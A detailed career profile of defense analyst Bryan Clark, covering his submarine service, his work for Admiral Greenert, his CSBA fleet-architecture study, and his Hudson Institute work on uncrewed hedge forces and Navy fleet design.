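# Bryan Clark's career: from Navy submarines to the Hudson Institute

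## Navy service and work for Admiral Greenert, 1982–2013

Bryan Clark is an American defense analyst who writes on naval forces, electronic warfare, autonomous systems and the military use of AI. He directs the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In debates on military AI, he argues from the perspective of a military user. He spent about 25 years in uniform, mostly in or around submarines, and then worked on strategy for the Navy's most senior officer before turning to uncrewed fleets and AI-assisted command.

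That officer is the Chief of Naval Operations (CNO). Despite the title, the CNO does not command fleets in combat. Regional and functional commanders direct American military operations, while the service chiefs recruit, train and equip the forces those commanders use. The CNO heads the Navy's headquarters staff and advises civilian leaders, and so exerts influence through plans, budgets and persuasion.

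The Navy's headquarters staff, called OPNAV, decides what the Navy needs, and separate acquisition organizations buy it. OPNAV's Assessment Division checks plans before the money is spent. Its analysts model campaigns against possible enemies, look for missions the planned fleet could not carry out, and advise on which purchases would do most to fill those gaps. The Quadrennial Defense Review was a similar but larger review of strategy, forces and budgets that Congress required from the Department of Defense every four years until the National Defense Strategy replaced it.

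### In submarines

The fullest record of Clark's early career is Defense News' *Bryan Clark*, a conference speaker's biography from his years at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), the think tank that hired him in 2013. He enlisted in 1982 and entered the Navy's nuclear training program as a machinist's mate, a sailor who runs the pumps, turbines and other machinery of a propulsion plant. The Navy then selected him for a program that sends enlisted sailors to university to become officers. He studied chemistry and philosophy at the University of Idaho, graduated in 1988, and repeated nuclear training as an officer.

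In November 1990 Clark joined USS Alabama, a submarine that carries Trident nuclear missiles. He served in its Gold crew, which took turns at sea with the Blue crew. He looked after torpedoes and fire control (the equipment that calculates where to aim), then the chemistry and radiation safety of the reactor plant, and then became assistant weapons officer. After a short spell on USS Alexander Hamilton, he returned to Alabama and qualified as both engineer officer and weapons officer. In November 1993 he went ashore to the Trident Training Facility, where he ran tactics training. The biography places the facility in Bangor, Maine, which must be a mistake for the submarine base at Bangor, Washington.

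He went back to sea in June 1996 as engineer officer, or chief engineer, of USS Georgia. The chief engineer of a nuclear submarine is responsible to the captain for the reactor, the propulsion machinery and the electrical plant, including their maintenance and the training of every sailor who stands watch over them. Officers must pass an examination at the Navy's reactor headquarters before they can hold the job. Clark made five patrols in Georgia and took the boat through the first extended refit of any Trident submarine.

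His next post was executive officer, or second in command, of Moored Training Ship 635 in Charleston, South Carolina, the former submarine Sam Rayburn. The Navy keeps it at a pier so that students can learn on a working reactor. More than 2,000 operators qualified there under his direction. In August 2001 he became operations officer of the whole training unit, responsible for its facilities and physical security. After the September 11 attacks the following month, he added guards, new defenses ashore and patrols on the water to protect two nuclear-powered ships and more than 1,600 people.

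The biographies disagree on how many submarines Clark served on as chief engineer. CSBA (2013) named only Georgia when it announced his hiring. A later biography on the site of GovExec, a publisher for government readers, describes him as "chief engineer of two nuclear submarines". The detailed record lists one tour as engineer, on Georgia, and a qualification earned earlier on Alabama. Someone shortening that record could easily have mistaken the qualification for a second tour, so one is the safer count.

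The biographies also leave a gap between Clark's time at the training unit and his move to Navy headquarters in 2004. He may have earned his master's degree in national security studies in those years, at the National War College, a one-year school in Washington for senior officers and officials, but none of the biographies gives a date for it. GovExec's biography also lists graduate research in chemistry at the University of Washington, again without a date.

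### At Navy headquarters

From 2004 to 2011 Clark worked at OPNAV, where he led studies in the Assessment Division and took part in the 2006 and 2010 defense reviews. CSBA listed his main subjects as modeling and simulation, strategic planning, and "institutional reform and governance". Modeling here means calculating how a campaign might go under stated assumptions about factors such as missile ranges and ship numbers, then changing the assumptions to find out which of them determine the result. Much of the division's work is secret and the biographies name no particular study, so little of what Clark concluded in those seven years is public. The public report of the 2010 review announced that the Navy and Air Force were developing Air-Sea Battle, a joint concept for fighting an enemy whose missiles and sensors can hold American forces at a distance.

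Clark was probably a civilian for the second half of this period. According to the Hudson Institute's *Bryan Clark*, he retired from the Navy in 2008, three years before the headquarters work ended. That date is consistent with CSBA's reference to a "25-year military career", which, starting in 1982, would have ended in 2007 or 2008.

Clark's awards also suggest, though less firmly, that he stayed on as a civil servant. He received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, and what his biographies call the "Department of the Navy Superior Service Medal". The Navy has no military decoration of that name. The Defense Superior Service Medal is military, but it comes from the Department of Defense. The likelier match is the Department of the Navy's Superior Civilian Service Award, which goes to civilian employees. No biography says outright that he became a civil servant, so this remains an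 inference, though a fairly strong one.

Senator Roger Wicker introduced Clark as "a retired Navy commander", a rank one grade below captain, when he opened the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Options and Considerations for Achieving a 355-Ship Navy from Naval Analysts* (2017).

### Special assistant to the CNO

Admiral Jonathan Greenert, himself a submariner, became CNO in September 2011. Clark served him as special assistant and as director of his Commander's Action Group. An action group is a small staff that works directly for a senior commander on strategy, speeches and special projects. Departments in a large headquarters bargain over its positions, and each protects its own ship or aircraft programs. An action group answers only to the commander, so it can draft a view independent of the departments. Its director can advise the commander directly but controls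 no ships and almost no budget.

No biography says when Clark began working for Greenert. His earlier headquarters work ended in 2011, the year Greenert took office, so late 2011 is the best guess. CSBA announced on October 21, 2013 that he was leaving the post to join it. The two men may have known each other before. The Cipher Brief's *Defining the Ends, Means, and Ways of SCS Strategy* lists the Navy's chief financial officer, or N8, among Greenert's earlier jobs, and the Assessment Division is part of N8. Greenert later joined the advisory board of Clark's center at Hudson. At a House hearing on undersea warfare in 2015, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Game Changers* (2016), Clark called Vice Admiral Michael Connor, a former commander of the submarine force, "my former boss". None of the biographies mention Connor, so it is unclear when Clark worked for him.

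CSBA and Hudson both credit Clark with leading the development of Navy strategy and with new initiatives in four areas:

- electromagnetic spectrum operations, which means using the radio, radar and other frequencies on which sensing and communication depend, and denying them to an enemy
- undersea warfare
- expeditionary operations, the business of landing and supporting forces far from home bases
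- personnel and readiness management, which keeps enough trained sailors and working ships available to deploy

These summaries come from an employer and don't describe the initiatives themselves. Two articles that Greenert published in 2012 are a better guide to the ideas circulating in his office. Greenert is the only named author of "Imminent Domain," and published accounts also attribute "Payloads over Platforms" to him. Nobody has publicly credited Clark with drafting either article, so they are evidence of the ideas around him and should not be counted as his writing.

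### "Payloads over Platforms"

Greenert tried out the first idea in a speech to a naval convention in April 2012. Breaking Defense's *Modular ‘Trucks’ Will Rule The Waves* (2012) reported that he wanted "trucks with modular payloads". He said that the Navy instead built each new radar, sonar or missile into a ship or aircraft designed around it, producing a "high-end integrated sports car" that was hard to change. The Navy had upgraded the Aegis air-defense system on its destroyers and cruisers many times, but at great expense, because parts such as the radar are built into the ship's structure.

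The article followed in July in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. Robbin Laird and Ed Timperlake quoted it at length in a commentary for Breaking Defense (2012), a trade news site. A hull can serve for half a century, as the carrier Enterprise had, while the threats around it keep changing. If the Navy develops weapons, sensors and uncrewed vehicles separately from hulls, it can replace these payloads and keep the ship. Production also gets cheaper, because a yard that builds the same design for decades keeps getting better at building it. Greenert compared this approach to Apple's, whose devices gave outsiders a reason to write apps for them.

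In April he had warned, "You can't have open architecture run wild." People install a clever device on a ship and forget that somebody has to maintain it, connect it to everything else aboard and teach sailors to use it.

A passage on stealth drew most of the attention. According to Small Wars Journal's *This Week at War* (2012), Greenert expected adversaries to eventually detect even the stealthiest aircraft with unusual radar waveforms and powerful computers. Many readers took this as an attack on the F-35, the costly stealth fighter that the Navy was preparing to buy. Greenert's staff replied that he had meant future stealth, not the F-35. Laird and Timperlake accepted this explanation, but Proceedings' *A New Kind of Carrier Air Wing* (2012) likened it to Humpty Dumpty's claim that his words mean whatever he chooses.

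A more serious problem, according to the same article, was that none of the aircraft planned for the carriers was designed as a truck, and most of the bombs they would drop had short ranges. The Navy would therefore need high-performance aircraft to carry the bombs close to the target for at least two more decades. An uncrewed aircraft might serve as a truck, but on a combat mission it "leaves its brains behind" because it needs a radio link to a human controller, and China would attack such links early in a war. For the near term, the article proposed flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. The alternative is to let the uncrewed aircraft make more decisions itself, a subject Clark took up after he left the Navy.

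### "Imminent Domain"

In *Imminent Domain*, published in December, Greenert (2012) argued that the electromagnetic spectrum and cyberspace had merged into one environment, because almost every military computer network now ran partly over radio. The Navy still treated that environment as support for fighting at sea, on land and in the air. Greenert wanted it to rank as a domain of war alongside those three, or as "perhaps even more important".

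Greenert, taking submarines as his model, wanted the whole fleet to make a habit of limiting its radio and radar emissions. In the First World War, submarines stayed mostly on the surface and dived to attack. By the Cold War they spent almost all their time submerged, and their crews had learned how sound travels through water and how to use it to find an enemy. Because an enemy could also hear them, designers and crews made a habit of keeping everything aboard quiet.

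This first meant knowing, in real time, who was transmitting and from where. Greenert thought the Navy could borrow much of the technology from industry, because 4G phones already monitor the signals around them to stay connected. Ships would also have to become harder to detect. The Navy's SPY-1 radars are powerful enough to help engage missiles outside the atmosphere, but that power makes them easy to detect and identify. A radar that shifts frequency, transmits in short bursts and uses narrow beams is harder for an enemy to detect and identify, but it requires equipment that software can alter. Greenert thought the hardest change would be in command. Officers could authorize a bomb or missile attack quickly, but they generally had to plan jamming and cyber operations before the mission. He wanted them to direct all of these together during a battle.

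The comparison with submarines has limits. Greenert conceded that individuals and companies crowd the spectrum, as they never did the deep ocean. A submarine can also do much of its work by listening, while a ship that defends others against missiles usually has to switch on its radar to see them coming. Greenert's proposal to put more transmitters on uncrewed vehicles, away from the ship, partly addresses this problem. As proof that the Navy could spread such skills, he cited Iraq, where more than 700 sailors helped the Army defeat radio-controlled bombs between 2006 and 2011. That effort succeeded, but against a much simpler opponent than the ones he had in mind.

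Clark has backed the central claim under his own name. In December 2015 the Pentagon's chief information officer raised the possibility of calling the spectrum a domain. In CSBA's *DoD CIO Says Spectrum May Become Warfighting Domain* (2015), Clark said officials were choosing their words too carefully because they feared turf battles like those cyberspace had set off. He still called the move "very encouraging" and said the label would help guide how forces operate.

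### The White House and statements on China

In *4-Star Admiral Wants to Confront China. White House Says Not So Fast*, a Navy Times article (Larter, 2016), Clark said that while he was Greenert's aide, the National Security Council regularly vetted the CNO's statements on China and the South China Sea. Clark said the council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, did this to send a coherent message.

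In the same report, two unnamed defense officials told Larter that Susan Rice, the national security adviser, had imposed a "gag order" on military leaders before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in March 2016. The Obama administration denied it, according to International Business Times' *South China Sea Controversy*, but the denial did not address Clark's account of earlier years. An administration official quoted by Larter came close to confirming the general practice, saying "it's no secret that we coordinate messaging" across agencies, on China as on everything else. Clark had been in a position to see what he described, but the report only paraphrases his account and gives no example of a sentence that the White House cut or softened.

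Vetting of this kind makes a CNO's public tone a poor measure of the CNO's opinions. Clark had distinguished between the two a few months earlier, when Greenert's successor, Admiral John Richardson, began to speak more sharply about Beijing. He told Larter (2016), in *U.S. Navy’s top officer takes tougher line on China*, that Richardson was responding to harsher Chinese rhetoric and, being new to the job, could be a little more confrontational. Clark said of the two admirals' actual views, "I would say it's about the same."

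## Studies of the future fleet at CSBA, 2013–2019

In October 2013, Clark left Greenert's staff to become a senior fellow at CSBA, which studies whether American strategy, forces and budgets match. Its president, Andrew Krepinevich, had worked in the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compares the long-term military strengths of the United States and its rivals. That office commissioned studies from Clark, as did the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military technology.

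The work resembled what Clark had done in the Navy's Assessment Division, except that he could now set his own assumptions and publish the results. He explained the difference at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2017, published as *An Independent Fleet Assessment of the U.S. Navy* (2018). He said the Secretary of Defense judges the Navy's budget against a fixed set of scenarios and uses them to "grade your homework". If those scenarios are wrong about the future, the Navy may plan the wrong fleet.

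### Submarines and the spectrum

At CSBA, Clark continued to work on undersea warfare and the electromagnetic spectrum, two of the subjects he had handled for Greenert. In October 2015 he told a House subcommittee that submarines would become easier to detect. Quietness gives little protection against an enemy who sends out low-frequency sound and listens for the echo, or who looks for the disturbance a hull leaves in the water. Clark expected faster computers to make these methods practical.

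Clark expected submarines to become easier to detect, so he proposed a "family of undersea systems." Large crewed submarines would stay farther from hostile coasts and send uncrewed vehicles, sensors and weapons ahead, much as an aircraft carrier sends aircraft. He did not say when detection would improve enough to force this change.

Clark returned to the electromagnetic spectrum in *Winning the Invisible War* (2019), written with Whitney McNamara and Timothy Walton. They argued that the United States had neglected electronic warfare after the Cold War while China and Russia invested in it. They recommended making American forces harder to find and predict instead of answering each Chinese or Russian jammer with a better one. The forces would use sensors that only listen, brief low-power transmissions, and jammers that share information and adapt during a battle. Greenert had made a similar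 case for quieter ships in 2012.

### "Restoring American Seapower"

Clark's largest project at CSBA was a fleet study required by Congress. The 2016 defense authorization act called for three separate studies of the fleet the Navy would need around 2030: one from a Navy team, one from a federally funded research center and one from a nonprofit think tank. MITRE was the research center and CSBA was the think tank, with Clark leading its team. Congress asked for a fleet architecture, meaning the number and types of ships and aircraft in a navy and how it groups, bases and uses them.

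The Navy based its fleet requirement on current war plans and ship types. Clark, Haynes and colleagues (2017) argued in *Restoring American Seapower* that this reasoning was circular. The requirement had stayed near 300 ships since 2007, even as China built a modern fleet and Russia invaded Ukraine.

Clark's team started with the wars it most wanted to prevent. China might seize the Senkaku Islands from Japan, or Russia might overrun the Baltic states, before American reinforcements could arrive. Reversing such a gain would take a much larger war. The team therefore looked for ways to stop an attack as it happened, or to punish it immediately, and worked out which ships each region would need.

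It then calculated how many ships the fleet would need to keep those ships on station. A ship on the Navy's standard 36-month cycle is deployed about 19 percent of the time, so the Navy needs about five ships to keep one overseas. Long ocean crossings and major overhauls raise that number, while overseas bases and rotating crews lower it. Much of the final total therefore depends on assumptions about crews and repairs.

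The team also tested its fleet in wargames, exercises in which people make decisions for opposing sides. According to the introduction, the ninth chapter gives the results, but that chapter covers only costs and building schedules.

### A fleet in two parts

The study divided the deployed fleet into Deterrence Forces and a single Maneuver Force. The Deterrence Forces would stay in nine regions, from the Arctic to the South China Sea, and each would train for its own waters and likely enemy. They would consist mainly of submarines, missile-carrying surface ships and amphibious ships. The Maneuver Force, built around two large aircraft carriers, would move through the Pacific and Indian Oceans and reinforce whichever region needed it.

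Clark and Bryan McGrath, a coauthor of the study and former destroyer captain, wrote about the reasoning behind it. A destroyer can fire its missiles within minutes, while a carrier group needs hours of flying to deliver as much firepower. Even unsuccessful attacks can slow the carrier down, because it has to keep maneuvering and protecting the aircraft on its deck. But the missile ships soon run out of ammunition and have to leave to reload. The carriers would arrive as the missile ships withdrew, and could keep fighting far longer.

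This plan required more small warships. In his written testimony to the Senate, Clark (2017), in *Options and Considerations for Achieving a 355-ship Navy*, set the CSBA fleet beside the goal the Navy had announced in December 2016:

| Ship type | Navy goal | CSBA fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft carriers | 12 | 12 |
| Amphibious ships, including light carriers | 38 | 39 |
| Destroyers and cruisers | 104 | 74 |
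| Frigates and littoral combat ships | 52 | 71 |
| Attack submarines | 66 | 66 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 12 | 12 |
| Supply, transport and support ships | 71 | 66 |
| **Official total** | **355** | **340** |
| Patrol vessels outside the official total | 13 | 42 |

Clark called this a "Big-Small" mix, as opposed to the usual "Hi-Low" mix of a few excellent ships and many cheap ones. A small ship would carry the same kinds of defenses and weapons as a large one, only fewer of them. The new frigate would displace 4,000 to 5,000 tons, compared with about 3,100 for the littoral combat ship, the lightly armed vessel the Navy was then buying. The frigate would hunt submarines and carry enough air-defense missiles to protect other ships. The patrol vessels would displace 600 to 700 tons and carry four to eight missiles each.

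Ten light carriers, each initially carrying 20 to 25 F-35B jets, would take over everyday work from the large carriers. Despite Clark's warning about detection, the proposed fleet also included all 66 attack submarines in the Navy's goal.

### Uncrewed vessels

The study added 40 extra-large uncrewed surface vessels, 40 extra-large undersea vehicles and many smaller craft. The largest undersea vehicles could travel more than 1,500 nautical miles and stay out for over six months, laying mines, towing sonar or releasing smaller vehicles. The smallest, less than six inches across, would work in groups to jam or deceive enemy sonar. A frigate might direct uncrewed boats carrying decoys and jammers to draw missiles away from the crewed ships.

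Clark and colleagues did not expect these craft to replace many crewed ships. An enemy would jam long-range radio links, so a crewed ship would have to stay fairly close to control any weapons. In peacetime, an uncrewed boat in the South China Sea might mistake a curious fishing crew for attackers, so the Navy would probably not let it open fire. An opponent could then tamper with it or tow it away at little risk, which makes it a poor deterrent.

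Clark told the House Armed Services Committee that battle-management software was the hardest missing piece. It would have to identify a threat, choose the best weapon anywhere in the fleet and act faster than people could. He said many projects had worked on parts of the problem but none had fully solved it, so his team had assumed only modest progress. He thought the Navy might manage with a little over 300 crewed ships, instead of about 350, if the software were better.

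### Reconciling the totals

Senator Wicker opened the July 2017 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's seapower subcommittee by saying that Clark's study called for "a 382-ship Navy by 2030", at an added cost of $4 billion to $5 billion a year for shipbuilding. The fleet size, date and cost all need some explanation.

The total of 382 covers every crewed ship in the plan. The Navy's official count leaves out vessels that another ship must carry overseas, so it excludes the 42 patrol vessels and comes to 340. Neither total includes the 80 extra-large uncrewed craft. Congress had told all three teams to study the 2030 period, but the building schedule in Clark and colleagues doesn't complete the fleet until 2040, and the number of large carriers varies between eleven and twelve for most of the plan.

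The average extra cost depends on the years counted. The team estimated that its shipbuilding plan would cost $23.2 billion a year over 30 years, $3.5 billion more than the Navy's existing plan at $19.7 billion. Because most of the additional building comes early, the team's plan costs $103 billion more from 2017 to 2036, or about $5 billion a year, and slightly less than the Navy's after that. Wicker's range falls between the two averages. Operations and maintenance would add almost $2 billion a year, and the team left the cost of extra aircraft and sailors to later work.

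Clark told the senators that his 340 ships and the Navy's 355 were "about the same". The totals were close, but his fleet had 30 fewer large surface warships and 19 more small ones than the Navy's.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put the Navy's version at $26.6 billion a year for 30 years, $3.4 billion a year more than CSBA's figure for its own fleet. According to Clark, CBO's figure was about 25 percent above its estimate for the Navy's previous plan, which implies that CBO priced the old plan at roughly $21.3 billion a year, compared with CSBA's $19.7 billion. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from CBO's higher prices, and the rest from the Navy's choice of ships.

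### The objections

Representative Jim Langevin asked all three teams whether they had ignored what the country could afford. Clark replied in writing that CSBA had capped the cost increase at 20 percent, and that the Navy could save money by ordering ships in batches and at steadier intervals. The buildup would take 20 to 30 years, so later Congresses could speed it up or slow it down, but he thought it was important to start. The study also included a cheaper version, with three fewer new carriers and 14 fewer new submarines, that raised shipbuilding costs by only 4 percent.

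The objection about shipyards was harder to answer. The plan called for three attack submarines in 2020 and four a year from 2021 to 2028. At the time, the yards were building two a year and preparing to build a new class of ballistic missile submarine. Clark and his colleagues budgeted $263 million to prepare for the higher rate, drawing on Congressional Research Service estimates. Eric Labs of CBO told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the two submarine yards might need about $3 billion in new facilities just to reach three a year. He also expected that the seven main Navy shipyards would need about 40 percent more workers.

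In March, Clark had told the House panel that Electric Boat, the Connecticut submarine builder, would be close to its limit with the work already planned, and he urged Congress to pay for facilities and training. The study also estimated the cost of a slower schedule of three submarines a year, which would reach 66 in 2042 instead of 2035 but still looked ambitious compared with Labs's estimate.

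Senator Mike Rounds doubted that the Navy could maintain a larger fleet when the submarine USS Boise was waiting at a dock for repairs. Clark had argued earlier in the hearing that the fleet was wearing out because it was too small for the number of deployments, so more ships would ease the strain. He also suggested refusing some deployments in the meantime. But a shortage of repair docks limited submarine maintenance, and adding ships would not by itself fix that.

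Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain at the Center for a New American Security, disagreed sharply with Clark over the frigate. Hendrix wanted one that cost $700 million to $850 million and concentrated on fighting ships and submarines. He warned that adding the air defense Clark wanted would push the price past $1 billion, at which point the Navy might as well buy more destroyers. CSBA estimated that the first frigate would cost $879 million, which was above Hendrix's range.

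Clark based his case for air defense on the frigate on how the Navy already used its destroyers and cruisers. Carrier groups needed 60 of the planned 104, and missile-defense patrols needed at least 40 more. That left almost none to escort supply ships, so frigates would have to do it, and they would be little use to those ships unless they could shoot down missiles. His argument is strong, provided the Navy can keep the price low enough to buy 71 frigates.

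MITRE disagreed with CSBA about uncrewed craft. Sunoy Banerjee, who presented MITRE's study, told the House Armed Services Committee that uncrewed craft had a large role under water, but that MITRE had given them less emphasis on the surface and in the air. MITRE doubted that the Navy could keep them connected under jamming and cyberattack. The Navy team, by contrast, proposed robotic patrol boats with four cruise missiles each. Clark took a middle position, sharing many of MITRE's doubts but proposing to address them by keeping crewed ships nearby to take control.

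### What became of the recommendations

The Navy did not adopt any of the three studies as its plan. Rear Admiral Jesse Wilson, who ran the Assessment Division, told the House panel that the CNO had endorsed none of them and that the Navy would draw on the ideas it found promising. He also said there was "not a lot of difference in the DNA" of the three teams, since Clark had once worked in his division. Agreement among the studies was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated teams would have been.

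Congress made a 355-ship fleet national policy in December 2017, but the Navy still had fewer than 300 ships in 2025. Submarine production never came near four a year. The yards delivered a little over one a year in the early 2020s, so the doubts about their capacity were justified.

Other proposals got as far as trials. In 2022 the Navy put 20 F-35B jets aboard the amphibious ship USS Tripoli to test the ship as a light carrier, but it did not order the purpose-built version. It retired its old patrol ships without buying the missile-armed replacements. In 2019 it ordered its first extra-large undersea vehicles, called Orca, from Boeing. The first did not arrive until the end of 2023, and the Navy had ordered only a handful of the proposed 40.

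The Navy at first came to agree with Clark about the frigate. In 2020 it chose a version of the FREMM, a European design, with 32 missile cells and equipment for fighting aircraft, ships and submarines. This version, the Constellation class, was much larger than the ship CSBA had proposed, at more than 7,000 tons. The Navy then changed the design so heavily that it lost most of the benefit of starting from a proven one. The expected price rose above $1 billion a ship, as Hendrix had warned, and the first delivery was delayed by about three years.

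In November 2025 the Navy canceled all but the first two ships. The next month it announced a simpler frigate based on the Coast Guard's National Security Cutter, whose first version would have no built-in vertical missile cells. At the 2017 hearing, Hendrix had suggested both the FREMM and the cutter as starting points. The cutter-based frigate is closer than the FREMM-based one to the lightly armed ship that Clark had told the same senators not to buy.

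## Directing a defense center at the Hudson Institute

Clark moved from CSBA to the Hudson Institute around the beginning of 2020. According to Hudson's biography, his time at CSBA ended in 2019, but CSBA listed him as a senior fellow on *Mosaic Warfare*, a report it published in February 2020. Both can be right, since think tanks often publish reports months after the authors finish writing them. No biography gives a reason for the move.

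At Hudson, Clark soon returned to fleet design. In June 2020, he told a House subcommittee that the Navy needed groups of ships in many different sizes so it could match its response to the provocation (Clark, 2020). In October, Clark and Walton proposed a new fleet plan in *American Sea Power at a Crossroads*. According to the Hudson Institute's newsletter summary, the plan favored smaller, simpler ships that need fewer sailors.

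### The center and its advisers

By March 2021 Hudson had opened the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology, with Clark in charge. According to the Hudson Institute's *Hudson Launches New Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*, the center's researchers would study new ways of fighting, the weapons these require and what they would cost. They would begin with information and decision-making. Hudson argued that American forces had relied too much on wearing enemies down by destroying their forces, and should aim to outmaneuver and out-decide them. It expected tools for handling information to matter as much in this century as chemistry and physics had in the last.

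The center started with three people: Clark, Timothy Walton as a fellow and Dan Patt as a part-time adjunct fellow. Walton is now a senior fellow, and Patt still writes with Clark. Shane Dennin has joined as a research fellow, and he and Walton published a report on aerial refueling in October 2026.

Four of the seven founding advisers worked in industry. Christian Brose was chief strategy officer of Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons. William Conley was chief technology officer of Mercury Systems, which makes electronics for radars and jammers. Tony Ierardi, a retired Army general, worked for the military software company Rebellion Defense, and John Evans ran Carillon Technologies. The other three were Greenert, the retired Air Force general Michael Fantini, and Jaymie Durnan of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does defense research for the government.

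### Who pays for the work

Clark testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee about electromagnetic spectrum operations on March 19, 2021. Witnesses from outside government have to declare related funding, and Clark reported these sums on the House Armed Services Committee's *Disclosure Form for Witnesses*:

| Year | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Department of Defense | $85,278 | Electromagnetic warfare strategy |
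| 2020 | Department of Defense | $27,461 | Electromagnetic warfare strategy |
| 2021 | BAE Systems | $55,480 | Support for Clark's center |
| 2020 | Lockheed Martin | $75,000 | General support for Hudson |
| 2019 | Lockheed Martin | $85,000 | General support for Hudson |
| 2018 | Lockheed Martin | $60,000 | General support for Hudson |

The payments on the form total $388,219. Lockheed's payments for 2018 and 2019, totaling $145,000, went to Hudson before or as Clark arrived. Its 2020 payment also went to Hudson as a whole. BAE's was the only company payment on the form meant for the center. Both Defense Department payments came under one contract, whose number begins with the code for the Navy's surface warfare center at Crane, Indiana, which specializes in electronic warfare. Clark reported no money from foreign governments.

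Money from arms makers can bias defense analysis even if nobody asks for a particular conclusion. A company can pay for research on subjects related to what it sells, and a center that needs its grant renewed has a reason not to criticize the company's products. BAE makes electronic warfare equipment, and Clark was telling Congress that the United States had neglected electronic warfare. But he had argued this at CSBA in 2019, before the center existed, so BAE's payment can't explain his opinion and at most helped him keep working on the subject.

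The disclosure rules cover only money from the previous 36 months that is related to the subject of the hearing, so the table does not show the center's full budget. They apply to the witness and the organization the witness represents. Clark represented Hudson, so he did not have to say who had paid for his spectrum research at CSBA, although he had published it less than two years before. Witnesses must declare their own positions at interested companies but not their advisers' jobs, so Anduril would not appear on the form unless it had also given money. The rules apply only to testimony, not to published reports or interviews with journalists.

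### "Righting the Ship"

Six years after the first Hudson fleet study, *Righting the Ship* (2026), by Clark, Byrd and Patt, returned to fleet design. Hudson released the report on November 3. Clark had previewed it in July on a Defense & Aerospace Report podcast, also titled *Righting the Ship* (2026), where the hosts began by asking whether the number of ships is the right measure of naval power. Clark's 2017 study gives a reason to doubt that it is, since his fleet and the Navy's had similar totals but very different ships.

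Clark wrote in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a December 2025 article for *Seapower* magazine, that the fleet was stretched between countering China's "gray-zone" pressure, which stops short of open war, and defending merchant ships in the Middle East. Shipyards were delivering new vessels later and later, existing ships were less ready, and recruiters were struggling to catch up. He proposed "hedge forces," whereas in 2017 he had responded to a similar complaint by asking for more ships.

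A hedge force is a small force built for one dangerous but unlikely problem, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Navy needs its ordinary ships for many jobs, and it can't afford enough of them to be sure of winning every possible war. If a hedge force can delay or disrupt the worst attacks, the rest of the fleet doesn't have to be large enough to handle them alone.

Clark wanted hedge forces to consist mostly of uncrewed craft and to stay close to where they would fight. Keeping them there saves money, since a boat based in the region needs far fewer spares than a ship that deploys from the United States. But bases close enough to be useful are also within range of Chinese missiles, and the United States needs an ally's permission to use most of them.

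For Taiwan, Clark pointed to a plan the Pentagon was already testing under the name "hellscape." Drone boats, undersea vehicles and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target, then dive into it) would attack the ships carrying Chinese troops across the strait. Clark's main evidence that this could work was Ukraine, which had lost its navy but used uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles to push Russia's Black Sea Fleet to the far side of Crimea and reopen Ukraine's shipping lanes. However, the Black Sea is small, and Ukraine launched the boats from its own coast. American forces would need to have the boats in place before the war began.

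Clark also reported in the article that, based on Hudson's wargames and modeling, an uncrewed missile boat works best with 16 to 32 weapons. A boat with fewer often can't get through a target's defenses alone, so several boats have to coordinate their attack. A boat with more is easier to detect, may not fire everything before the enemy strikes, and is valuable enough for the enemy to fire several salvos at it. The largest of the three uncrewed vessels in the Navy's Modular Attack Surface Craft program would carry 16 missiles, the bottom of Clark's range.

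### Uncrewed craft on their own

*Righting the Ship* draws on wargames that Hudson ran from 2024 to 2026. The games were set between 2035 and 2040, according to Janes' *Wargames underscore value of hedge or tailored forces touted by CNO*. China was blockading Taiwan, and Russia used the opportunity to threaten NATO. Players also fought Iranian forces around the Red Sea. The players included serving American and allied military personnel, government officials and people from industry.

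In an invasion, troop transports have to cross the strait, where drones can wait for them, but ships enforcing a blockade can stand farther off and keep merchant ships away by threatening to attack. A force designed to sink transports may therefore have much less to shoot at in a blockade. The second crisis, in Europe, prevents the Navy from solving the first by sending everything it has to the Pacific.

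Clark's conclusion from the games contradicts his earlier work. In 2017 he wanted crewed ships to stay close to uncrewed ones in case of jamming. In July 2026 he said that such teams waste the strengths of both partners (Fabey, 2026, *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*). The Navy had experimented with uncrewed craft for more than a decade, Clark said, but mostly as extra sensors, decoys or missile magazines for crewed ships. He wanted it to develop ways for uncrewed craft to fight without crewed partners.

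His argument is clearest for stealthy craft. A submarine or an F-35 survives by staying hidden, and a noisy or visible drone beside it gives it away. The drone therefore has to be as stealthy as its partner, and it needs enough range to set out from far away, because a launch nearby would attract attention. Drones are appealing because the Navy could buy many and risk losing them, but a drone with both stealth and long range is too complicated and expensive for that. The argument is weaker for surface ships, which an enemy can usually see anyway. Fabey reported that Clark conceded a medium-sized uncrewed vessel could usefully carry spare missiles for a carrier group.

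The crewed ship was there to identify targets and decide whether to fire when the radio link failed. Without it, uncrewed forces have to do this on their own, which requires much better battle-management software than Clark assumed in 2017. A wargame can show how commanders would use such forces, but not whether the Navy will have the software, because the game's designers decide beforehand how well the machines of 2035 will work.

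Clark argued in *Seapower* that hedge forces based nearby would deter an attack because they could respond quickly, "potentially automatically." Letting them fire automatically would remove the hesitation that made uncrewed boats a poor deterrent in his 2017 study, but it would also increase the risk to innocent fishing crews. It would be especially dangerous in a blockade, where merchant ships, coast guards and warships mix and both governments may still hope to avoid a war.

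### What the Navy took from Clark

The Navy's leaders had taken up hedge forces months before the report appeared. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, promoted them from the beginning of 2026. In a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, published as *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations*, he said the idea built on Clark's work at Hudson. In February the Navy issued a two-page summary of its Hedge Strategy, with a chart marked "Derived from Clark and Patt."

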